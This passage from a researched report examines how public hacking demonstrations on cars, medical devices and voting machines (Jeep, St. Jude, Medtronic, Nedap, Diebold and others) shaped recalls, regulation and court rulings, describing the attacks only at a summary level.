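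The recall changed only part of the company's plan, which already included writing to every affected owner. The company now mailed them a USB stick with the update, so that they didn't have to download it, and had to report its progress to NHTSA every quarter. FCA US wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015) that exploiting the flaw had required physical access to a vehicle. Miller and Valasek did need that access to develop the attack, and had bought a Jeep to practise on, but they could then attack other people's cars without touching them.

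In its August filing for a further recall of some 2015 models, FCA US conceded that some of the radio's security problems had gone unnoticed at launch. NHTSA also checked whether Harman had sold vulnerable radios to other companies. It closed its investigation in January 2016 after concluding that Harman had not, according to SC Media's *NHTSA closes investigation into Fiat Chrysler vehicle hack* (2016).

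### How many cars got the repair

Repairs started quickly, according to FCA US's quarterly reports. In the first report, in October 2015, the company counted 38% of the recalled vehicles as remedied. The figure rose to 68% in January 2016, 80% in July 2016, 96% in October 2016 and 98.6% in July 2017.

Vehicles counted as "remedied" included those with the new software installed, those the company had inspected and found not to need the repair, and those returned to inventory. The definition does not mention the USB sticks. A dealer who installs an update can record it, but it is unclear how FCA US would have known whether an owner had used the stick. If the company counted delivered sticks as repairs, the true share of updated cars could be much lower.

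It is also unclear why FCA US added about 225,000 vehicles to the total in one quarter in late 2016, after adding about 76,000 in the quarter before. More notices to owners may have helped. In July 2016, FCA US gave September 2015 as the end of its owner notification, but the later table gives June 2017. The company may also have changed how it classified vehicles. Its count of those scrapped, stolen or exported fell from 7,603 to 2,117 over the campaign, although scrapped vehicles rarely return to use. The early figures are therefore better evidence of what the recall achieved than the final 98.6%, though the uncertainty about the sticks affects them too.

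GM published no comparable figures. Its wireless update had the great advantage of not requiring owners to do anything, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how many cars received it.

### Why the responses differed

Both attacks reached the brakes through a cellular link, so remote access cannot explain the difference between GM and FCA US. It still seems to have been important, because publicity without it had achieved little in 2013. That year, Miller and Valasek named the Ford and the Toyota, published their methods and put a *Forbes* reporter behind the wheel for a video. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, Miller said that the manufacturers "blew us off" because the attack required physical access.

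Demonstrating remote access without naming the carmaker did not achieve much. The university researchers covered the Impala's logos with masking tape for television, so owners could not know that their cars were affected or demand a repair, and reporters had no company to question. GM already knew, so naming the company could only have added outside pressure. Nor does public naming explain why GM eventually acted, because the wireless updates began before a car blog recognised the Impala in the 2015 broadcast.

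Film alone was not enough either. The GM hack had appeared on television twice, the second time only months before the Jeep article. That broadcast showed a reporter driving an unidentified car around a closed course, and "People couldn't relate it to real life," Miller said in an article reproduced in Packet Storm's *We're Just At The Beginning Of The Auto Hacking Era*. Miller had helped make the Jeep film, so he had an interest in the comparison, but his explanation is plausible. The Jeep film both named the car and took it onto a public highway, so these two cases cannot show whether the name or the highway mattered more.

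Technical difficulty explains why GM had no cheap repair, but not why it felt able to wait for one. FCA US had been building cars with corrected software for a year, and its carrier's block removed the known long-range route. GM's block leaked, and in 2010 the company had no working method for updating the older units over the air. Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego team, largely accepts that GM had no repair it could deliver. He told WIRED that car makers lacked abilities that desktop software companies took for granted. But FCA US could not update its cars over the air either, and had to rely on USB sticks and dealers. The GM researchers had assumed that a repair would mean bringing in the cars one by one, probably through a recall. That would have been slow and expensive, but nothing in GM's explanation shows that it was impossible.

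A public demonstration in 2010 would also have reached an industry much less ready to respond than it was in 2015. Massimilla pointed out that in July 2015 GM fixed a flaw in its OnStar iPhone app within two days of hearing about it. An app is far easier to update than a car, but by then GM at least had people whose job was to respond. FCA US had five more years to prepare than GM had in 2010, yet it left its older cars unpatched for eighteen months while the flaw was not yet public.

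NHTSA acted differently in the two cases. The university team warned it in 2010, but there is no sign that it pressed GM for a recall. It may not have known which car was involved. Savage says his team withheld the make and model when it briefed government agencies, though it is unclear whether NHTSA was one of them. In 2015, NHTSA staff discussed the Jeep flaw with FCA US on 15 and 17 July but, by the company's account, asked for a recall only on 21 July, the day the article appeared. The staff had received the researchers' full report the day before, which could also have changed their minds. Either way, Miller and Valasek had supplied the reason for the request, so NHTSA's pressure was probably one of the ways the demonstration worked, rather than a separate cause.

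FCA US was also in serious trouble with NHTSA over other recalls. On 18 May 2015, the U.S. Department of Transportation called a hearing on whether the company had failed to repair defects and notify owners (*U.S. DOT Announces Fiat Chrysler Public Hearing and Issues Special Order*, 2015). By the hearing on 2 July, the case covered 23 recalls and more than 11 million vehicles, according to the department's *U.S. DOT announces Fiat Chrysler enforcement action* (2015). The company accepted a $105 million penalty, the largest NHTSA had ever imposed, and three years of oversight by an independent monitor. The penalty consisted of $70 million in cash, $20 million to be spent on work such as improving recalls, and $15 million due only if the company committed further violations.

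According to the official papers, FCA US filed the Jeep recall on 23 July, the day before the date of this settlement, which is described in Fiat Chrysler Automobiles' *FCA US reaches consensual resolution of NHTSA investigation on 23 recall campaigns* (2015). Scientific American placed the recall shortly after the settlement. The Jeep radio was not among the 23 recalls, but the company must have been close to settling with NHTSA when the agency asked for another recall, which was a very bad time to refuse. This may well explain why it agreed within two days while denying that there was a legal defect. The settlement also required the company to improve the pace and effectiveness of its recalls, which may have contributed to the high repair rate.

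The earlier penalties cannot explain why NHTSA took up this particular flaw, or why it asked for a recall on the day the article appeared. The demonstration best explains both. But FCA US already had a patch and was in a weak position to fight its regulator again. A similar film about a maker in a stronger position might have led only to letters like those FCA US had already planned to send.

### Savage's case for secrecy and Miller's for publicity

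Miller told WIRED that he and Valasek chose a public spectacle because the university research "didn't have the impact we wanted to have." They also wanted to draw other researchers into the field, so they published their methods in detail. Levin reported that FCA US opposed the release of the code as dangerous. Miller and Valasek argued that it would help car makers learn to block intrusions.

The publicity had drawbacks. At least two car makers had planned to announce that they would cooperate with security researchers but pulled back after the Jeep disclosure, according to Joshua Corman of the security group I Am The Cavalry, quoted by Packet Storm. The hoped-for wave of research also did not follow. More than three years later, Miller knew of only one other group that had produced similar work, the Keen Security Lab in China, which hacked a Tesla.

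Savage thinks publishing the OnStar attack in 2010 might have done more harm than good, because even a partial description could have helped criminals rebuild it when GM had no way to protect drivers. He has seen no evidence that anyone else discovered the attack during the five years it remained usable, though he concedes that a government's hackers could have used it unnoticed. His argument is strongest for the first months, when secrecy gave GM time to look for a repair. It is weaker after the researchers had shown that the network block was incomplete, because by then GM had been told twice and millions of drivers still did not know their cars were exposed.

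Savage no longer thinks car makers deserve so much patience. He told WIRED that protecting cars had become a question of "resources and will" rather than ignorance, and that he might make different choices with a new exploit. In August 2015, his team showed that it could take over cars through a device that drivers plug into their dashboards for insurance. This time, the team publicly named every company whose flaws it had used.

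## Medical devices: repeated demonstrations before one regulator, 2008 to 2026

Two car hacks differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but medical devices provide a longer series. Since 2008, researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger can send commands to heart implants and drug pumps, and each time the same agency, the FDA, has had to decide what to do. The first demonstration led to no recall. Eleven years later, the device maker Medtronic recalled insulin pumps within about two weeks of researchers showing FDA officials a phone app that could be used to kill the people wearing them. The FDA's habits had changed a great deal by then without any change in its legal powers over device security.

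### A defibrillator on a laboratory bench

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a strong shock if the rhythm becomes life-threatening. Doctors adjust it by radio, using a unit called a programmer, which spares the patient another operation. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008) tested whether a stranger could also adjust one Medtronic model this way, which had been on the US market since 2003.

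The researchers recorded the signals between the programmer and the defibrillator with a radio controlled by an ordinary PC. To decode the signals, they entered a patient name made up of As and looked for the repeating pattern. They found that the defibrillator sent names, diagnoses and heart readings without encryption. When they played recorded commands back to it, the defibrillator changed its settings, turned off therapies and delivered a shock. They could also keep it communicating, which could run down a battery that only surgery can replace.

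The defibrillator in the experiment was on a bench, the attacks worked from a few centimetres away, and the team replayed commands only to the device they had recorded them from. Halperin and colleagues did not try to extend the range, but they pointed out that newer implants also used a radio band meant for longer distances. They withheld the details an attacker would need and built prototype defences powered by the incoming radio signal instead of the implant's battery. One sounded a warning when someone tried to communicate with the implant.

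### Insulin pumps on stage

In August 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a diabetic security researcher who had experimented on his own equipment, described how an attacker could control an insulin pump and falsify a blood-sugar monitor's readings (Robertson, *Insulin pumps, monitors vulnerable to hacking*, 2011). Radcliffe withheld the maker's name and his exact technique. Three weeks later he named Medtronic because, he said, it had not answered his calls and emails even after DHS had introduced them. Medtronic would not discuss its dealings with him (Robertson, *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk*, 2011).

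Medtronic had told users that turning off the pump's wireless function would protect them. Radcliffe replied that users could not turn off the function he had used, so the pump needed a deeper repair. He still advised patients to keep using their pumps, because the attack was hard to carry out.

That October, Barnaby Jack, then at the security company McAfee, took control of a pump from up to 300 feet away at a conference in Miami. He told The Washington Times (2011) that he could keep it dispensing until it was empty. In 2012, he repeated the attack on a pump strapped to a mannequin. The American College of Cardiology's *Hack Attacks* (2012) describes the antenna as six feet long. That size makes a hidden attack at that range less plausible, although McAfee's technology chief argued that an attacker could make the equipment smaller.

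Jack then moved on to heart implants, inspired by the 2008 study. In IOActive's *Broken Hearts* (2013), he put the reliable range for a newer defibrillator at about 50 feet with an unmodified antenna. An attacker needed the implant's serial and model numbers to connect, but Jack's software could find implants without knowing either in advance. According to iTnews' *Hacking humans*, he showed an 830-volt shock delivered to a pacemaker from over 30 feet. The device must have been a defibrillator, since Jack explained that pacemakers cannot deliver high-voltage shocks. He died a week before he was due to present his implant research at a conference in 2013, according to Wikiwand's *Barnaby Jack*. He had withheld the details, so outsiders could check much less of his work than of the 2008 paper.

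### The audit that followed Radcliffe's talk

Radcliffe's demonstration has the best-documented link to an official response. The same month, Representatives Anna Eshoo and Edward Markey cited his findings when they asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to examine the risks of wireless medical devices. GAO started work in August 2011 and reported a year later.

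GAO's *Medical Devices* (2012) examined how the FDA had reviewed the defibrillator and the insulin pump that researchers had since hacked. GAO looked at eight areas of security, such as access control and the handling of patches. In its 2001 and 2006 reviews, the FDA had considered accidental problems, such as radio interference, in four of these areas, but it had not considered deliberate attacks in any of the eight. The FDA told GAO that until recently it had not thought of such attacks as a realistic possibility.

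This is unusually direct evidence of what demonstrations can do. The FDA already had the power to judge whether a device was safe, but it had not considered deliberate attacks when doing so. GAO also doubted that the FDA would notice an attack, because the FDA's system for reporting injuries and malfunctions relied on people who might not recognise a security problem.

GAO recommended that the FDA plan for deliberate attacks, and the FDA's parent department agreed. *Hacking Threats to Implantable Medical Devices Call For Improved FDA Oversight*, from Edward Markey's office, presented the recommendations as a response to the demonstrations. The FDA published draft guidance in June 2013 and a final version in October 2014, a little over three years after Radcliffe's talk. The nonbinding guidance listed the security information makers should include when they applied to sell a new device. It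 did not apply to pumps that patients were already wearing.

In December 2016, the FDA issued further guidance covering devices already in use. It expected makers to tell customers about any flaw that posed an unacceptable risk within 30 days and fix it within 60. Makers that did so, and shared information about threats, could avoid some formal reporting. The FDA also repeated that most patches made only for security did not need its advance approval.

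### Hospira's pumps and the year of private warnings

Hospitals use infusion pumps to deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. In May 2014, the researcher Billy Rios told DHS about vulnerabilities in a Hospira pump, the LifeCare PCA. The worst flaw let anyone who could reach the pump over a network take full control of its communications module without a password.

The FDA issued its first warning on 13 May 2015. Rios wrote in a blog post, reported by Fortune (2015), that the authorities had ignored him for over a year and acted only after a second researcher published similar findings. "Ignored" is too strong, because according to ICS-CERT's *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2015), the DHS team responsible for industrial control systems had been working with Hospira since May 2014, and a corrected version of the pump was awaiting FDA clearance.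 But hospitals using the pump got no public warning during that year, and in June 2015 Rios complained in a blog post, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *'Medjacking' Threat Has Hospitals Alarmed*, that they still had no fix after more than 400 days. Officials had had the private report all along, so the second researcher's publication is the most likely reason for the timing of the warning.

Hospira disputed how serious the flaws were, saying that nobody could operate the LifeCare pump remotely because a clinician had to program the dose at the pump. Rios maintained that an attacker who replaced the software on the pump's main board could make the pump do anything. Hospira did confirm that another of its pumps, the Symbiq, could be controlled remotely. DHS posted a notice about the Symbiq on a restricted website on 23 June and made the notice public about a month later. On 31 July, the FDA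 urged hospitals to stop using the Symbiq.

That advice did Hospira little harm. Mintz's *Drug Pumps Are Vulnerable to Hacking, FDA Warns* (2015) says that the FDA banned imports of Symbiq pumps from Hospira's Costa Rica plant in 2012 over quality problems, and that Hospira announced in 2013 that it would retire the model. The FDA's warning was still useful because other companies were selling Symbiq pumps that Hospira no longer supplied.

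The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015) suggested disconnecting the pumps from the network until they were replaced, but cautioned that staff would then have to update each pump's drug library by hand and could make mistakes. Neither the FDA nor Hospira knew of any real attack on the pump, but typing errors are common in hospitals.

### St. Jude and the short seller

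In 2016, the security company MedSec examined heart implants from several major makers and concluded that St. Jude Medical's had serious flaws. Without telling St. Jude, it took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that specialises in short selling, or betting that a company's share price will fall. About three months later, on 25 August, the two published the findings, and Muddy Waters disclosed that it would profit if St. Jude's shares fell.

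The report concerned Merlin@home, a bedside unit that collects data from a patient's implant. The report described one attack that could make the implant pace the heart at a dangerous rate and another that could drain the implant's battery. St. Jude's shares fell as much as 10% that day but closed down 5%. The next day, the company called the report "false and misleading", according to Reuters' *St. Jude Calls Report of Cyber Flaw in Heart Monitors "False and Misleading"* (2016).

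Researchers at the University of Michigan soon gave St. Jude some support. *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016) reported their view that the evidence did not prove the flaws existed, though that did not mean the device was safe. One of the researchers, Kevin Fu, had helped lead the 2008 defibrillator study, so the group was unlikely to be complacent about implants.

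On 9 January 2017, the FDA and DHS confirmed that the bedside unit had vulnerabilities, and St. Jude released a patch. Officials held back their warning until the patch was ready (Abdollah and Perrone, 2017, *US warns of unusual cybersecurity flaw in heart devices*). In April, the FDA sent a warning letter to Abbott, which had bought St. Jude in January. In it, the FDA alleged that security failures had made some heart devices "adulterated", the legal term for a product that does not meet required standards. The FDA also faulted St. Jude for not properly accounting for an outside security assessment from April 2014. Like the Jeep's maker, St. Jude had received a warning from its own contractor more than two years before outsiders published anything.

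The short seller's motive therefore damaged the finding's reputation for a few months but did not make it wrong. It is less clear whether the motive sped up the repair. The patch came four and a half months after the report, while the earlier private assessment had not produced an adequate repair in more than two years. This is good evidence that going public sped up the repair, but much weaker evidence that betting against the shares did. By the time St. Jude sued, the shares were only about 3% below their level before the report. Abbott's pending purchase, worth about $25 billion, gave St. Jude another reason to resolve the matter quickly. The repair was also fairly easy, because the bedside units could receive it over their normal connections.

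The financial interest did more harm to the advice patients received. In the report, as reposted by Hedge Fund Alpha, a cardiologist who was a medical adviser to MedSec and sat on its board said he was recommending that his patients unplug their bedside units. The FDA told patients to keep the units plugged in. It had concluded that the health benefits outweighed the security risks, as Fortune (2017) reported, and a patient who unplugged the unit would not have received the patch.

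St. Jude sued Muddy Waters, MedSec and three people connected with them in September 2016 for defamation, deceptive trade practices and conspiracy. It asked for punitive damages and Muddy Waters's trading profits, according to Courthouse News. Abbott inherited the suit and continued it after the FDA had confirmed the flaws. In May 2017, Muddy Waters published part of Abbott's settlement offer, which would have barred it from telling the FDA or DHS about security flaws in Abbott's devices without a subpoena. Even with a subpoena, it would have had to notify Abbott and wait 14 days. Star Tribune's *Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs* (2017) includes Abbott's reply that the next sentence, which Muddy Waters left out, disclaimed any wish to interfere with government inquiries. The terms could still have kept flaws from regulators, who can only ask about a flaw if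 they have reason to suspect one. The companies settled in February 2018, so the court never ruled on whether the report was defamatory.

### When the repair can harm the patient

Doctors had objected to simple security fixes for years. In 2012, Fu asked the American College of Cardiology's reporter to imagine an unconscious patient whose malfunctioning pacemaker is protected by a password. An emergency doctor who has never met the patient needs immediate access to the device, and the password may prevent it. Encryption can also use battery power, and replacing an implant's battery requires surgery.

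In August 2017, following the dispute over St. Jude's devices, the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 of the company's pacemakers in the United States for a software update. The new software required any device communicating with a pacemaker to prove it had permission. Patients did not need surgery, but the bedside unit could not deliver the update, so each patient had to visit a clinic. The pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode for about three minutes while the software loaded.

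The FDA published failure rates from the company's earlier software updates. Applied to all 465,000 pacemakers, they give the following estimates:

| Possible result of the update | Earlier rate | Expected number among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The update fails and the old software reloads | 0.161% | about 750 |
| The pacemaker loses its current settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

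There were no known attacks on these pacemakers. If an attack is as bad for a patient as a complete failure, and lost settings do no lasting harm, updating every pacemaker makes sense only if it would prevent more than about 14 attacks over the pacemakers' remaining lives. Reasonable doctors could disagree about whether to update. A clinic can respond at once to a failed update, but not to an attack in the street. But an attacker has to be within radio range of a particular patient, and most patients have no enemies who would try this.

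The FDA and Abbott recommended that doctors discuss the update at the patient's next regular visit and consider having emergency pacing equipment ready for patients who depended entirely on their pacemakers. They advised against removing the devices. The 465,000 is therefore the number of pacemakers eligible for the update, not the number repaired. Patients who declined the update were also making a medical decision, unlike drivers who did not install an update from a USB stick.

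Abbott later released a second update for other implants, including defibrillators. Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices* reports that the update also addressed batteries that ran down too early, a problem the FDA considered unrelated to security. This gave patients whose batteries might run down early a much better reason to accept the update.

### A recall with nothing to install

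In August 2018, Rios and another researcher, Jonathan Butts, showed at a conference how an attacker could tamper with programmers, the devices doctors use to adjust Medtronic's heart implants. They had first reported the problem in January 2017. Two months after the talk, Medtronic stopped the programmers from downloading updates over the internet, and technicians had to install updates by USB.

They also showed that an attacker could send commands to some of Medtronic's older insulin pumps. Medtronic and the authorities warned patients but announced no plan to replace the pumps. So the researchers built a phone app that could use the flaw to withhold insulin or deliver a fatal dose, and demonstrated it to FDA officials in mid-June 2019, as WIRED reported the following month. Medtronic started a recall on 27 June.

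The short interval suggests that the app had an effect, but Medtronic and the FDA would have needed time to identify the affected models and prepare an exchange offer, so some of that work had probably begun before mid-June. It is more likely that the app settled a disagreement about urgency than that it started the recall.

The flaw was already old when Medtronic (2019) credited Radcliffe, Jack and another researcher, Nathanael Paul, as well as Rios, Butts and their colleague Jesse Young. Almost eight years had passed since Radcliffe named the company and said that the pump needed a deeper repair. Medtronic could not provide one because it had no way to update the affected models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *Cybersecurity Risk with Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Prompts FDA Warning* (2019).

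Medtronic told US patients to ask their doctors about changing to a newer pump. It offered an exchange for $399 until the end of the year, and otherwise the cost depended on the patient's insurance, Medical Xpress (2019) reported. Patients who could not get another pump were advised not to connect theirs to other companies' equipment and to unplug Medtronic's USB accessory when not using it, according to The Register (2019).

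For some patients, that advice took away the pump's main attraction. Because the pump accepted outside commands, they had built their own systems that read a blood-sugar sensor and adjusted the insulin automatically. Switching to a more secure pump would have ended this unless its maker offered a similar feature. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT522K Insulin Pump* (2020) lists the recall as Class 2, the agency's middle category.

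### Did the FDA become quicker?

The intervals between a warning or demonstration and the next important step became much shorter, though not steadily.

| Starting point | Later step | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radcliffe names Medtronic, August 2011 | Recall of insulin pumps, June 2019 | 7 years 10 months |
| Rios reports LifeCare flaws privately, May 2014 | FDA warning, May 2015 | About 12 months |
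| DHS posts restricted Symbiq notice, June 2015 | FDA urges hospitals to stop using the pump, July 2015 | 38 days |
| Muddy Waters publishes, August 2016 | Patch for bedside unit, January 2017 | 4½ months |
| Muddy Waters publishes, August 2016 | Pacemaker recall, August 2017 | 12 months |
| Rios and Butts present programmer flaw, August 2018 | Medtronic disables online updates, October 2018 | 2 months |
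| Rios and Butts show the FDA their app, June 2019 | Recall of insulin pumps, June 2019 | About 2 weeks |

The first and last rows end with the same recall, so the response looks fast when counted from the app but very slow when counted from Radcliffe's demonstration. The response to the programmer flaw came two months after the public talk but 21 months after the private report.

Much of the remaining difference in response time comes from the remedy available. Advising hospitals to stop using a discontinued pump, or turning off a download service, is quicker than rewriting the software of a pacemaker inside a patient, which also needs more testing. The FDA could not have cut the year between the Muddy Waters report and the pacemaker recall to two weeks just by taking security more seriously.

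Still, by 2019 the agency, which had not thought deliberate attacks realistic, was meeting hackers and watching their demonstrations. In 2021, it made Fu its first acting director of medical device security. The researchers' persistence probably had a lot to do with this, but it was not the only influence. In May 2017, a wave of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, disrupted hospitals in Britain and elsewhere. Officials could then see how an attack on a computer could affect patients without watching a demonstration on a simulated one.

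### The power to refuse an insecure device

Similar flaws had persisted under guidance alone. In March 2019, DHS warned that the radio system in many of Medtronic's newer defibrillators neither checked who was sending commands nor encrypted them. Halperin and colleagues had reported the same basic weaknesses in an older model eleven years earlier.

In a spending law signed in December 2022, Congress made security a legal requirement for medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A maker applying to sell one must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. It must also have processes to keep the device secure and supply patches, and must list the device's software components. The requirements took effect in March 2023, and that October the FDA began turning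 away applications that lacked this information.

The demonstrations helped make the case for the law, but no single one explains its timing. The law came more than fourteen years after the first demonstration and after years of real attacks on hospitals. The FDA had also been asking Congress for such powers since 2018.

The FDA revised its guidance in June 2025 to explain how makers should meet the new requirements. It has much more power over new devices than it had in 2014, because it can now keep a device off the market if the maker ignores security. But the law does not apply to devices the FDA cleared or approved before the requirements took effect, unless the maker seeks approval for a change. It would not have covered the insulin pumps recalled in 2019, and an order to patch them would have been useless because Medtronic had built them without a way to install a patch.

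## Voting machines: similar demonstrations before different authorities

A single agency judged nearly all the medical-device demonstrations, but many authorities had to judge the ones on voting machines. These demonstrations showed much the same thing, that someone with brief access to a machine can change the votes or the software that counts them. California restricted its machines about a week after its researchers' first reports in 2007. Georgia received a similar report in 2021 and put off updating the software until after the 2024 election.

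### Eight votes in Florida

In Leon County, Florida, a Diebold scanner read paper ballots and kept the totals on a removable memory card. In 2005, the county's election supervisor, Ion Sancho, let the campaign group Black Box Voting test the system. Bridges (2005) reported in *Test shows voter fraud is possible* that the testers could not break in from outside the office but changed the totals once they were at the computer.

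On 13 December, the Finnish programmer Harri Hursti tried again using only a memory card. Pynchon (2006), a campaigner who took part, describes the test in *The Hursti Hack and Its Importance to Our Nation*. Sancho picked a scanner at random and printed the usual report showing that it held no votes. Eight people then voted on whether the card could be used to hack the system. Two voted yes and six voted no, but the scanner reported seven yes and one no. The county's central computer accepted the false result.

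Hursti had added yes votes to the card and subtracted no votes. The result implies that yes started at plus five and no at minus five. The two real yes votes became seven and the six real no votes became one, so the total still matched the eight ballots. A small program on the card printed zeros at the start to hide the false numbers. Only a hand count of the paper ballots would have revealed the change.

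Sancho had obtained permission to replace Leon County's system an hour before the test, so the test did not cause the county to drop it. But it led California's secretary of state to commission a review of the scanner's software. In *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (2006), Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop confirmed Hursti's attack and found 16 more bugs, some of which could give an attacker complete control of the scanner. They thought that programmers could fix the bugs in a few hours and that counties could manage the risk until then by guarding the memory cards. California approved the machines that month, with conditions.

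### One minute with a touchscreen

A touchscreen voting machine that stores votes only in its memory leaves nothing to recount. In *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine* (2006), Feldman, Halderman and Felten of Princeton University examined one that a private party had given them. Maryland and Georgia used this model statewide.

An attacker needed about a minute with the machine or its memory card to install new software. One of the researchers could pick the lock in under ten seconds, and the key was a common type also used for hotel minibars. The team's program moved votes to a chosen candidate and changed both stored copies of the records so that they agreed. It did nothing during pre-election tests. The team also wrote a virus that spread on the memory cards officials moved between machines, so an attacker with access to only one machine could infect many.

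### The Dutch minister and the accented letter

The Netherlands had an earlier warning. In 2004, an Irish government commission described how someone could swap the program chips in voting machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. When asked about this in parliament, the responsible Dutch minister replied that the Irish situation was fundamentally different.

Two years later, a campaign group borrowed one Nedap machine from a Dutch municipality and bought two from another. In *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*, Gonggrijp and Hengeveld describe about a month's work on the model, which 90% of Dutch voters used. The group replaced its program chips with their own. The new software set aside a chosen share of the votes and assigned them to a favoured party when the poll closed. It searched for the party by name, so an attacker could install the software years before anyone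 knew the candidates. After the supplier disputed the group's claim that the machine could play chess, they programmed it to play.

They also found that the machine's radio emissions revealed some votes. Its display normally refreshed about 72 times a second, but this fell to 58 when it showed an accented letter. One major party, the Christen Democratisch Appèl, had an accent in its full name. A listener with a cheap receiver could hear the difference from several metres away, and from up to 25 metres with one of the machines.

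The group presented its findings on national television on 4 October 2006, seven weeks before a general election. The minister had the Nedap machines sealed and fitted with chips that nobody could reprogram. The fix was narrow because an attacker could still swap the chips, and a later government-commissioned study found that the seals could be bypassed.

The radio leak had a much greater effect. When the intelligence service checked a rival touchscreen made by Sdu, it found that someone outside the polling station might be able to reconstruct the whole screen. Dutch law allowed approval only for machines that kept the ballot secret, so the minister suspended approval of the Sdu model three weeks before the election. The campaigners' threats of legal action also played a major part in the suspension. Jacobs and Pieters (2009), in *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, say the suspension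 affected about 10% of voters, including those in Amsterdam. Some districts got spare Nedap machines, and others used paper.

In September 2007, an official commission that included Jacobs recommended machines that would print a ballot for the voter to check. A prototype with enough shielding to block the radio leak weighed almost 100 kilograms, and testing thousands of machines individually looked impractical. In May 2008, the government chose paper ballots counted by hand. Pieters, in *Combatting electoral traces*, calls the radio leak the crucial issue. The campaigners had shown that someone could steal an election, but it was the threat to secrecy that gave the minister a clear legal reason to act.

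### Germany's constitutional test

Parts of Germany also used Nedap machines. In the 2005 federal election, they recorded about two million votes in 39 districts, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009). Two voters challenged the machines' use, and the case reached the Federal Constitutional Court after parliament rejected their complaints in December 2006.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) holds that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without special expert knowledge. Voters could not do this with machines that kept votes only in memory, so the court ruled that the machines and the rules that had allowed them were unconstitutional. It did not ask whether anyone was likely to tamper with the machines. Better locks or software would not have solved the problem, because ordinary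 voters still could not have checked the count.

DW's *E-Voting Judgment* (2009) reports that the court let the 2005 result stand because there was no evidence of errors, and that it did not rule out electronic voting permanently. The Dutch demonstration had strengthened the German campaign against the machines, but it could not have prompted complaints about an election held a year earlier. Its influence on the court is hard to judge.

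### India's tamper-proof machines

India's Election Commission had helped develop the voting machines it was being asked to question. It called them "fully tamper-proof" and maintained that flaws found in other countries' machines did not apply to India's.

The commission was right that India's machines were much simpler than Diebold's, with software fixed permanently inside a chip. But Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues (2010), in *Security Analysis of India's Electronic Voting Machines*, found that this simplicity made the hardware easier to imitate. Working with a machine from an anonymous source, they built a false display board that looked like the original and showed altered totals at the count. An attacker could use a phone to signal by radio which candidate it should favour. The first working version took less than a week to build, and its parts cost a few dollars. They also built a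 device small enough for a shirt pocket that clipped onto the memory chips and rewrote the votes. Votes were sometimes counted weeks after they were cast, so an insider could have had plenty of time to use it.

Police arrested one of the researchers, Hari Prasad, that August. The commission began looking at paper records later in 2010, after political parties asked for them. In 2013, India's Supreme Court called a paper trail an indispensable requirement of free and fair elections and told the commission to introduce one in stages. The government did not approve the money for about 1.6 million printers until 2017. By the 2019 general election, every constituency had machines that showed voters a printed slip behind a window before dropping it into a sealed box.

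The slips can expose a false display, but they do not prevent tampering. Officials normally count them for only five randomly chosen machines in each state assembly constituency or segment, and in 2024 the Supreme Court refused to order a full count. The parties and the court probably contributed more to the introduction of the slips than the researchers did, though the demonstration gave both a concrete reason to distrust the display.

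### California's second review

California's mild response in 2006 did not last. Debra Bowen, who became secretary of state in January 2007, had campaigned on voting machine security. She hired university teams to attack the systems of Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The teams had access to the machines and their source code, and they defeated the security of all three systems within weeks.

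On 3 August 2007, Bowen withdrew the state's approval of these systems and immediately restored it with conditions. Counties could generally use only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen in each polling place, mainly for voters with disabilities, and had to count all of its votes by hand from the printed record. They could use Hart's machines more widely, under stricter security rules. Bowen acted on the last possible day, because state law required six months' notice before such a change and the presidential primary was on 5 February 2008.

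The 2006 reviewers had already confirmed that an attacker could change an election without leaving a trace outside the paper ballots. The new review was broader, so its evidence was stronger, but the change of secretary of state explains much of the difference in response. Bowen could also restrict the touchscreens without cancelling an election, because counties already had scanners for paper ballots.

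### Virginia and the hackers' conference

Virginia acted twice against insecure voting machines, first in 2015. After machines malfunctioned in November 2014, the state's technology agency tested the WINVote, a touchscreen machine with a Wi-Fi connection. The wireless password was "abcde", and the software had not received a security patch since 2004. The agency's staff used the wireless connection to change votes in a test election. In April 2015, about eight weeks before a primary, the State Board of Elections decertified the WINVote immediately. Roughly 30 cities and counties had to find replacements.

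In July 2017, DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, opened its first Voting Village, where visitors could attack more than 25 pieces of election equipment. One researcher took control of a WINVote over Wi-Fi within minutes, using a flaw known since 2003. The organisers said visitors had broken into every machine in some way by the end of the weekend.

The WINVote demonstration was dramatic but a poor guide to current risk, because Virginia had already stopped using the machine. Other models at the conference were still in use there. State officials asked the technology agency to test Virginia's remaining paperless touchscreens, and on 8 September, two months before the election for governor, the board decertified them all, which affected 22 cities and counties.

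The conference very probably explains the date, but Virginia had already decided to phase out such machines. It had stopped buying them years earlier and had passed a law to retire them by 2020. Russian interference in the 2016 election had also made officials more nervous.

### Georgia and the code voters cannot read

Georgia kept using the model from the Princeton study for 13 years after the study came out. In 2019, a federal judge barred the state from using its paperless machines after that year. Georgia had already agreed to buy a new system from Dominion for about $107 million.

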